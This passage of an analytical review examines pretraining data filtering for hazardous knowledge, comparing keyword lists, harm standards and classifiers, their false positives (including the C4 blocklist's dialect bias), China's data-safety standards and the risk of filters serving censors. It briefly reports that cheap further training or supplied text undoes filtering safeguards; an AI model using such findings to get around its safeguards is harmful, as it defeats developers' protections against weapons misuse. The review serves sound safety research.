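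The other assumption is that the classifier still wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless documents it receives. Those documents now share vocabulary with the hazards and are the hardest to judge. If all four million of the classifier's mistakes were on documents containing listed terms, the list would prevent none of them. The hazardous share would stay at 1 per cent, and the classifier would wrongly flag 12 per cent of the harmless documents it received.

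The real classifier removed a good deal of the documents it checked. O'Brien and colleagues released another model for which they had raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, well above the setting in their main experiments. The filter then removed 0.94 per cent of documents in the main phase, or about one in nine of those the blocklist had flagged. This isn't an error rate, because some of the removed documents contained proxy knowledge, which is much more common than serious hazards, but it does make an error rate of 1 per cent look optimistic.

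A higher threshold would improve precision. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, read samples of what their classifier flagged, and found that these matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. They don't report how many samples they read, so it is hard to estimate precision for the whole corpus, but their filter may have been much more precise than the invented filter.

### How much a narrow list can remove

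If most removed documents are harmless, a developer might prefer a list of only the gravest hazards. The protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, gives some evidence on how far a list can shrink. They defined six groups of proteins, each inside the one before:

- proteins from all viruses, together with close relatives of those proteins
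- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- proteins from influenza A

Removing viruses that infect humans from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model took out 0.11 per cent of the entries. The model's error in filling in hidden parts of viral proteins rose by 0.102 units. Removing the widest group took out 4.8 per cent, about 42 times as many entries, and the error rose by 0.161 units. The narrower filter thus had nearly two thirds of the effect of the widest one.

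That favours a fairly narrow list, but the effect was mainly on human viruses that are not pathogens of concern, above all the retroviruses. These are not the viruses that someone worried about pandemics would most want a filter to affect. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. The better an unfiltered model was at a virus family, the more a filter tended to reduce its performance, since a filter can only prevent a model from gaining an ability it would otherwise have gained.

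Predictions about mutations show the same pattern. The researchers measured how well the models' rankings of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses from the training data lowered average agreement by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

If removing every virus barely affected predictions about influenza's family, removing influenza alone would presumably have done little too. Listing a feared pathogen may therefore have less effect than expected, at least until models become good enough at predictions about that pathogen for excluding its data to make a difference.

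This remains a guess, because Maiwald and colleagues trained models only with the four widest groups removed. They trained no model with just the pathogens of concern or just influenza A removed, so the experiment can't show what a short list of the gravest hazards would achieve. At the largest model size, they tested only the two widest filters. They also trained each model only once, which makes small differences between filters hard to interpret.

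As noted earlier, further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance cheaply.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Another way to lose less harmless text is to remove only part of a document. If one paragraph of a long article is hazardous, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports experiments with a filter that scores each token separately. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

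Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. A keyword list can't make that distinction. The researchers then tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In the first, they left the tokens in the text as context, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the second, they replaced each token with a placeholder.

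For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance, and both became more effective as the models got larger.

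The document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.94) than the token classifier (0.89), though the scores aren't strictly comparable because one is calculated over documents and the other over tokens. As in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier with the higher score didn't produce the better filter.

The researchers also tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. Even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it removed nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text, and then training a larger model on what was left. A crude but broad definition can therefore work for a developer with plenty of computing power, although the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

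A developer also doesn't need people to mark every hazardous phrase. A token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens.

These results may not carry over to a harm standard, because the classifier learned to recognise a subject, medicine. Whether a sentence is dangerous may depend on the paragraphs around it or on another document. A related limitation, acknowledged in the study, is that some tokens could strongly affect a model's abilities without being classified as relevant.

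The two kinds of filtering also affected refusal training differently. The researchers trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. How finely a developer filters can therefore affect the safeguards it adds later.

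### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering resists tampering by training their models further, on up to 300 million tokens of biology text containing proxy knowledge. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

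This protection is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such a run costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is stronger for secret or scattered knowledge than for knowledge somebody has already collected.

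The explanation for the resistance is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered models' apparent advantage could disappear or reverse with no change in what the models had learned.

Token filtering seems harder to undo with further training than document filtering, though it is unclear by how much. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens needed nearly nine times as much further training to recover its medical ability as the one trained on filtered documents. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medicine and found a ratio of only about two in a model of roughly 1 billion parameters.

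Their document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered one, far fewer than the 300 million in the biology experiment. Part of the reason may be that they measured how well the model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their model questions. A model can probably pick up a field's style and vocabulary well before it learns the facts, so claims about durability depend a great deal on the measure.

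Someone who has the missing text can give it to a filtered model instead of training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put them to models with and without the matching summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An additional safeguard reduced their ability to use it, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

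O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, now worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the original paper was too optimistic about filtering and that companies are treating it as a robust solution. The paper had argued that people who could find the missing text would gain little by giving it to a model, since they could use it themselves. By autumn 2026, O'Brien no longer found this argument convincing, having come to rely on AI agents to run experiments despite knowing how to code.

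### Knowledge and behaviour

The results so far concern factual knowledge. Filtering has worked less well against harmful behaviour, such as writing abuse or agreeing to dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Models can produce toxic text without any precise knowledge, so there may be no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

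Experiments with image generators had similar results. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained models only on images that a safety filter had classed as safe, yet 16.6 per cent of the images the models produced were unsafe. The filter may have missed some unsafe training images, but a stricter one, which discarded another 14.7 per cent of the supposedly safe images, lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent. Models can apparently put together some unsafe images from harmless material.

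A broad harm standard might cover weapons, abuse and violent imagery together. Filtering is a plausible remedy for weapons content, but there is much less evidence that it works for abuse or violent imagery. A developer who applies one standard to all three could remove a great deal of text for little benefit.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments cleanly compares filtering by a list alone with filtering by a harm standard alone. Anthropic's experiment used the list only to supplement the classifier, while the biology experiment used the classifier only to review what the list had flagged. Maiwald and colleagues compared lists of different lengths, and the token study compared ways of removing a single subject. Glarou and Jaggi compared document filtering with token filtering and didn't test a keyword list.

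A fair comparison requires filters that remove equal numbers of documents, because a filter that removes more will usually catch more hazards, however hazards are defined. In the final phase of the biology experiment, the list alone removed nearly twice as many documents as the list followed by the classifier. Their similar scores may mean that the extra removals were mostly unnecessary. But the classifier might also have done better than the list if it had been set to remove as many documents.

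The classifier in that experiment was also a weak proxy for a harm standard. Its training data came largely from the same expert-selected papers that supplied the blocklist, so the two filters applied much the same definition in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took the existing test as their target and did not try to settle what knowledge is acceptable.

A fair comparison would need a test developed independently of both definitions. Otherwise, a list built from the test's own sources could score better than a standard written by specialists, even if the standard kept out more of what an attacker would need.

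## What gets removed by mistake

The filtering experiments mostly measured what models failed to learn. Finding the harmless documents a filter discards requires looking through what it removed, which researchers have done most thoroughly for filters against offensive language. These filters target a different harm than filters for weapons knowledge do, but developers build both from word lists or classifiers.

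### The C4 blocklist

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They discarded every page that contained any word from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Blocking a word like "sex" does little harm there because the user only loses a suggestion, but discarding every page that contains the word can remove medical advice.

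Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared the corpus with and without the blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed less than 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. This is probably partly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Measuring how densely the terms occur, as Chen and colleagues did with their list, would reduce this effect.

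Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69 per cent may have been hateful or obscene, so that figure isn't an error rate, but the list clearly removed a lot of ordinary writing.

The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of these and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of discussion of gay people's lives.

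The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a program that guesses a document's dialect from its wording, and estimated that the blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer pages, but its errors would have to be large to explain a gap this wide. One cause is that some listed words are less offensive, or not offensive, when members of a group use them among themselves.

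Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text, but some developers still use them. *Fietje* (2024), a report on a Dutch language model, describes a strict list that includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. Its author accepted losing some harmless text to get cleaner data for an already pretrained model, and planned to refine the list later.

### Word lists and classifiers on the same text

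*What Are They Filtering Out?*, the survey of 55 technical reports, also tested several filters on the same web pages. It took five samples of about 100,000 documents each, found the sentences that named people with Wikidata entries, and counted how many of these mentions each filter would remove. The study uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in the West such as African Americans.

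| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

The classifiers removed much less than the C4 list, partly because the study set two of them to flag only sentences that scored at least 0.8. But two of the three were less even-handed than the list. The list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men. The ratio was 3 for FastText and more than 4 for profanity-check, but about 1.2 for Perspective.

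The study didn't check how many of these removals were mistakes. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, so some of the imbalance probably comes from removing pornography, as intended.

It did find that the choice of filter matters a great deal. Only 36 per cent of the sentences that FastText flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, although developers have used both to remove toxic text. Of the two word lists, the C4 list mostly matched sexual terms, while Hatebase mostly matched terms about race and women. One of Hatebase's five most frequent matches was "married to". Anyone who reads the list can see that problem and delete the entry, but a classifier's mistakes can't be fixed this way.

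In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. One was a comment on a film that compared a drag queen to the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the share of mistakes in a whole corpus could be quite different.

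Of more than 70,000 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 list had flagged 99.3 per cent of those that mentioned Central Americans, while two classifiers had flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent. The C4 list also flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about other people (77 against 49 per cent). Hatebase flagged them less often, because its slurs don't include words about transgender people. A word list therefore makes more mistakes with sentences about a group when it contains words used to describe that group.

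Quality filters, which don't target harm, may remove more than either method. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, two filters that kept pages resembling Wikipedia or popular web links removed between 11 and 45 per cent of mentions, yet kept most of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters rather than toxicity classifiers may explain why such slang is scarce in one widely used corpus. A developer who finds a subject missing from a corpus shouldn't assume that the hazard filter removed it.

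### Separating harm from talk about harm

Many of these mistakes involve pages that discuss something harmful without promoting it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to build this distinction into their definition of harmful content in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). They covered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. For each, a page could be safe, "topical" or "toxic". A guide to recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while a page that encourages the disorder is toxic.

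They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply these categories to three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A perfect list of subjects would remove the pages in both rows, because they cover the same subjects. In C4, it would remove roughly three topical pages for every toxic one. The C4 blocklist's effect also appears to have been narrow. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl but only 0.5 per cent of C4, while the share of pages promoting illegal activity fell only from 0.8 to 0.7 per cent.

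A standard based on intent can in principle keep the topical pages. Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled. Of the pages it called toxic, 87 per cent were toxic, and it found 79 per cent of all the toxic pages. The corresponding figures for hate and violence were lower, at 73 and 61 per cent. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident, as news stories do. They then trained a much smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false positives were also such reports.

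Toxic pages made up a far larger share of the test set than they do of the web, so, as in the earlier base-rate example, a larger share of what the filter removed from a real corpus would be harmless. The categories may also suit weapons knowledge less well than hate, because readers can learn something dangerous from a neutral, well-meant scientific paper. A filter that kept every document written with innocent intentions would keep some of the worst ones.

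### What lists have cost laboratories

Lists also hinder legitimate work outside AI, even when every entry is justified. In a 2010 study, Dias and colleagues measured how many papers scientists produced per million dollars of funding before and after the United States tightened its select agent rules in 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the select agent list, as a comparison.

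| Papers per million dollars | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Relative to research on that bacterium, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

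The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* blamed the laws in its headline, but Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, is more cautious. Morse, a CDC scientist who had co-chaired the committee behind the original rules, points out that Dias and colleagues didn't account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the growing share of salaries that scientists had to pay from grants. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks of 2001, which alone could have lowered the number of papers per dollar. The total number of papers on both listed agents went up.

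In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules had affected their collaborations, and about 40 per cent had spent research money on security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93 per cent agreed that these agents should be regulated. Much of researchers' criticism was that the 2005 rules applied the same controls to every listed agent despite large differences in danger. The government later responded by creating Tier 1 for the most dangerous agents.

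A training filter creates no paperwork for laboratories, so these burdens don't directly apply. The complaint about equal treatment still applies, because a filter that deletes every document on every listed subject treats all the subjects alike. A developer could instead delete documents about the most serious hazards at the first match and have a classifier review documents about the others.

### The intrusion software entry

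In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added an entry to their control list to protect people from government spying. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that Western companies had been selling surveillance software to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents. The entry defined "intrusion software" by its function, as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. The controls covered the technology for developing such software and products that operate or communicate with it.

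People who defend computers rely on much of the same technology. They test a network by attacking it and show that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the entry in 2015, it received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the entry covered more than its drafters intended, burdened legitimate transactions and could cripple security research, according to the department's later account, *Information Security Controls* (2021).

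The department withdrew the proposal, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to seek narrower wording. It failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The amended entry covers software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempts technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Hinck thought it unclear whether the changes would help legitimate security tools made for other purposes. The United States issued its own version in 2021, with a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations, so correcting the entry took about eight years.

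This entry was on a list but worked more like a standard, because it described a function and named no products. A list of the surveillance companies' products would have been easy to evade, but it would not have restricted defenders. A filter for hacking knowledge would face the same trade-off. An exemption for disclosing security flaws might work better for documents than for exports in one respect, because a security notice usually states its purpose.

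### Whether a standard makes fewer mistakes

A broadly worded standard can cover as much harmless material as a long list. When a federal advisory board recommended extending special oversight to research on all pathogens, the microbiologists' response *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* warned that the ambiguous definition would slow most microbiology in the United States. The prediction came from people who would have had to comply, but the risk is real, because reviewers who are unsure what a standard covers may send everything for review to be safe.

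A training filter's results depend heavily on which model applies the standard. Mendu and colleagues tuned a prompt for GPT-4o, then gave the same prompt to other models. GPT-4o found 79 per cent of the toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55 per cent, Gemma 2 found 23 per cent, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3 per cent. Today's models would probably do better, but nobody could have predicted these differences by reading the prompt.

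A classifier can use context that a word list ignores, and for offensive language this seems to reduce the number of harmless pages removed. But its mistakes depend on its training examples. If those examples include no news reports, the classifier may treat reporting as promotion. The developer can find such a pattern only by reading samples of the removed pages, and may never notice one that affects a small group of documents. People can predict many of a list's mistakes before running the filter, as the Dutch developer did with "zak".

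The threshold can also cause mistakes that have nothing to do with either definition. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual model, describes removing the 5 per cent of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Suppose 3.9 per cent of the pages are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues estimated for FineWeb. Even a perfect classifier would then have to remove harmless pages to reach 5 per cent, and they would make up more than a fifth of what it removed. (The two projects define toxicity differently, so this is only an illustration.)

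### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

How many harmless documents a developer should be willing to lose depends on the hazard. Let *p* be the probability that a document is hazardous, *H* the harm from keeping it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by removing it if it isn't. Removing the document is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

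Suppose a document, if hazardous, would be the only public source of a crucial fact about a weapon, and keeping it would be 999 times as bad as losing a harmless paper. The developer should then remove it if the chance that it is hazardous is above 0.1 per cent. If the model would learn the same fact from other documents anyway, keeping this one adds little harm. If that harm is only four times as bad as losing a harmless paper, the developer should remove the document only if the chance is above 20 per cent.

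Redundancy is a sound reason to keep a document only if other copies of its content will reach the model whatever the filter does. If ten documents contain the same fact and a developer keeps each because of the other nine, all ten stay in the corpus. The developer therefore has to judge copies as a group if the filter could catch them.

Published classifier thresholds differ widely. O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.01, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939. If the scores were true probabilities, the first threshold would imply that missing a target document is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless one, and the second that losing a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as missing a harmful one. Classifier scores are rarely true probabilities, and the projects had different aims, so the researchers may not have disagreed that much. But neither project published an estimate of how bad each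 kind of error is, which is needed to justify a threshold.

Redundancy also affects how much is lost when harmless documents are removed. *CleanBase* (2026), a study of databases that models search while answering, found that wrongly removing some documents made little difference when others contained the same knowledge. The same is probably true of basic chemistry in a training corpus, since thousands of pages explain it. It is less likely to be true of the only clinical report on a rare poisoning, or of dialects that are already scarce. After filtering, only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents were in African American English.

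A developer who is unsure about a document can rewrite it instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that rewriting harmful text and adding context greatly reduced the harmful content in a corpus. This approach seems better suited to hateful language than to technical instructions, which may stay useful to an attacker however carefully they are rewritten.

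False positives do more harm under other methods. Glarou and Jaggi trained models to get worse at predicting text on the removed subject. They note that the documents used for this need not be the same ones that the filter removes, so a developer could filter broadly but use only the clearest cases for the extra training. If the filter removes a harmless paper by mistake, the model only misses what it would have learned from that paper, but using the paper in the extra training could make the model worse at a legitimate subject. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary their classifier's accuracy, so the size of that damage is unknown.

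## Who decides what is hazardous, and who can check

Dodge and colleagues could study the C4 blocklist's mistakes because the list was public and they could rebuild the corpus without it. Outsiders can rarely do this for a current model. In most countries the developer decides what counts as hazardous, runs the filter and judges the result, usually without publishing the details. But China's government has published standards for what companies should keep out of training data.

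### The 31 risks in China's standards

Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the public, it must file the model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out what the company should check first. A revised version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025, along with GB/T 45652-2025, a companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data.

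Companies helped write these rules. The drafters of the services standard include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Both national standards are recommendations rather than law. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer based on a May 2024 draft, Bit Wise thought the services standard might become binding in practice, since companies have to show how they comply when they file a model.

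An annex to the services standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A separate annex recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with a minimum number for each risk in two of the groups.

| Group | Risks | Example | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Undermining national unity | At least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by region of origin | At least 100 |
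| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | No minimum |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health | No minimum |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | No minimum |

The minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so each company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500. It should update the library at least once a week and build classifiers that cover all 31 risks.

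The annex of risks was compulsory in TC260's 2024 document but is "for reference" in the final standard. The change has a limited effect because the main text still uses the list to define prohibited content, which it calls "illegal and unhealthy information". For training data, this definition mainly covers the 29 risks in the first four groups.

The data standard refers to the same 29 risks. Its draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), listed them in its own annex and had a compulsory annex on the keyword library. The final version has neither annex. It still requires keyword libraries but sets no minimum size, so the figure of 10,000 now appears only among the services standard's reference methods. It also requires separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language,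 which should reduce the accidental misses caused by a list in only one language.

### Limits on sources and samples

Under both final standards, a company starts by screening whole sources, such as websites, data suppliers or open datasets. It tests a sample before collecting from a source and another afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is prohibited, the company should not use the source at all.

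Suppose two websites have a million pages each. On one, 6 per cent of the pages contain prohibited content, so the company has to give up the whole site, including 940,000 harmless pages. On the other, 4 per cent do, so the company may use the site but has to look for the 40,000 prohibited pages. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but here a small difference leads to very different results.

The company then filters everything it has collected, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. To test the result, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass. These figures are the same in the 2024 document and both final standards, although the services standard applies them separately to text, images and other types of data.

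The software test is weaker than its higher pass rate suggests. It uses keywords and classifiers, and the standards do not prevent a company from testing with the same ones it used for filtering. A document that the filter missed would then probably pass the test too.

A company can also pass by removing far too much, because the services standard doesn't limit how much harmless text a filter may discard. The standard does limit how often chatbots may refuse harmless questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer.

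### Weapons are almost absent from the list

The list of 31 risks does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although a company could probably classify weapons instructions as a national security risk or as content that other laws prohibit. The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could help create biological or chemical weapons, but did not explain how to test for this. Bit Wise notes that the later draft of the services standard removed the passage.

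Weapons knowledge came up again in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the framework calls for developers to exclude "sensitive" training data in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It isn't binding, and developers must decide for themselves which documents count as "sensitive". This is closer to a one-line harm standard than to the detailed list, with keyword quotas, that covers political content.

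### Entries that are really standards

Many entries on the list are themselves broad standards. One covers harm to "the national image", which could include almost any unwelcome news. Four of the five groups also end with a general entry, such as "other types of discriminatory content". These entries work like the catch-all controls in export law, so no one can confirm from the list alone that a document is allowed.

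Sample test questions give some idea of how broadly the entries might be applied. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a set partly created by an organisation central to drafting the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues found only one question about biological weapons in the set, and it concerned accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them.

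These questions are only indirect evidence of what filters remove from training data, because they are for testing chatbots and companies almost certainly have their own tests too. Better evidence is hard to get because, as Colville and colleagues point out, the companies don't publish their keyword lists and outsiders don't know exactly which criteria the CAC applies.

### Filters as tools for censors

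The Chinese case illustrates a wider objection. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for making AI safer work equally well no matter who chooses the goal. A filter that removes weapons knowledge could also remove the history of a massacre. They worry that governments can force companies to filter, and that companies can promote their owners' interests without users noticing.

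They define misuse narrowly because societies disagree about the limits of free speech. Their definition covers uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, and uses that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. A filter that removes weapons knowledge would not normally meet this definition, but a secret filter might if the company broadened it for its own benefit.

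Of the methods Ball and Hackemann consider, filtering before training is the hardest for a censor to use, because it requires expertise, access to the training process and a lot of computing power. It also has the deepest effect. They discuss the view that jailbreaks give people under censorship a kind of insurance, but jailbreaks cannot recover facts that the model never learned. The resistance to tampering that O'Brien and colleagues wanted from a filter would be just as useful to a censor.

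It is less clear how much existing censorship depends on filtering. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* investigation, which found that Chinese companies begin by removing problematic material from training data. But the same reporters saw one Chinese model write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal. The model could still produce the criticism, so a later safeguard censored it. Well-known events are also hard to filter out completely because many documents mention them in passing.

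The text that stays in the corpus can also matter. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a finished model on extra text rather than filtering its original data, but removing critical articles from a corpus would also increase the share of official ones.

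Ball and Hackemann discuss the objection that governments have simpler ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. But a ban applies only in the country that imposes it, while an open-weight model has the same omissions wherever people download it. Colville and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models created on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

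Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, because unprotected models could help criminals and terrorists. They also want researchers to consider misuse when they design safety methods, and users to have a choice of competing models. If several developers filtered different material, a user could at least notice the differences. Users could not make that comparison if all developers shared a single filter, like the one the Singapore Consensus proposes for weapons material.

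### Whether a closed list restrains a censor

A closed list should in theory restrain a censor more than a harm standard does, because a government that wants to remove a new subject has to add an entry. Ball and Hackemann also point out that keyword filters are suited to removing particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints.

China's list doesn't show this restraint, but it is a poor test because it isn't closed. Its general entries can cover new subjects, and the CAC also runs its own tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who told the *Financial Times* that the company failed its first official review for unclear reasons. It asked other companies for advice, made some guesses and passed the second time. The process took months. A company in this position has a strong reason to remove more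 than the standard requires. According to Language Log, some companies have their chatbots reject every question that touches on Xi.

The vagueness probably arises because nobody can measure harm to the national image. The same government set a numerical threshold for polysilicon production lines in its proposed export controls, so it can draft precise rules.

A general ban on content that harms society would probably have given officials at least as much freedom. The published list has the advantage that critics can quote its headings and compare them with the sample questions. But a list can't stop a government that is free to rewrite it. It restrains a censor mainly where courts, journalists or voters can object to a new entry, and only if the entries are narrow enough that people notice when officials go beyond them. In such a country, a government that wanted to use a list of pathogens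 against its critics would have to add a political entry in public.

### The disclosure dilemma

Publishing a list lets people check and contest it, but may also reveal what is dangerous. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to an idea can increase the risk even if the idea is already public. The danger depends on how detailed the list is. Naming ricin or smallpox reveals nothing, since the US government has published both names for years. An entry for an obscure technique or a hazard that few specialists have recognised could help an attacker much more.

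Publishing a classifier is risky because anyone could use it to sort public documents by how dangerous they are. This gives developers a reasonable safety argument for keeping it private, but the same argument is convenient for a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny. If the classifier and its threshold stay secret, a virologist who suspects that the filter removed a harmless field of research cannot prove it and has nothing specific to appeal.

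One compromise is to publish the subject headings and keep the detailed terms private. China does roughly this, publishing its headings while its companies keep their keywords private. How well this works depends on how specific the headings are. If a heading names a particular virus, a reader can predict most of what the filter will remove without seeing the keywords. But a heading such as "endangering national security" leaves nearly all the important decisions to the secret keywords.

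### What Europe requires developers to disclose

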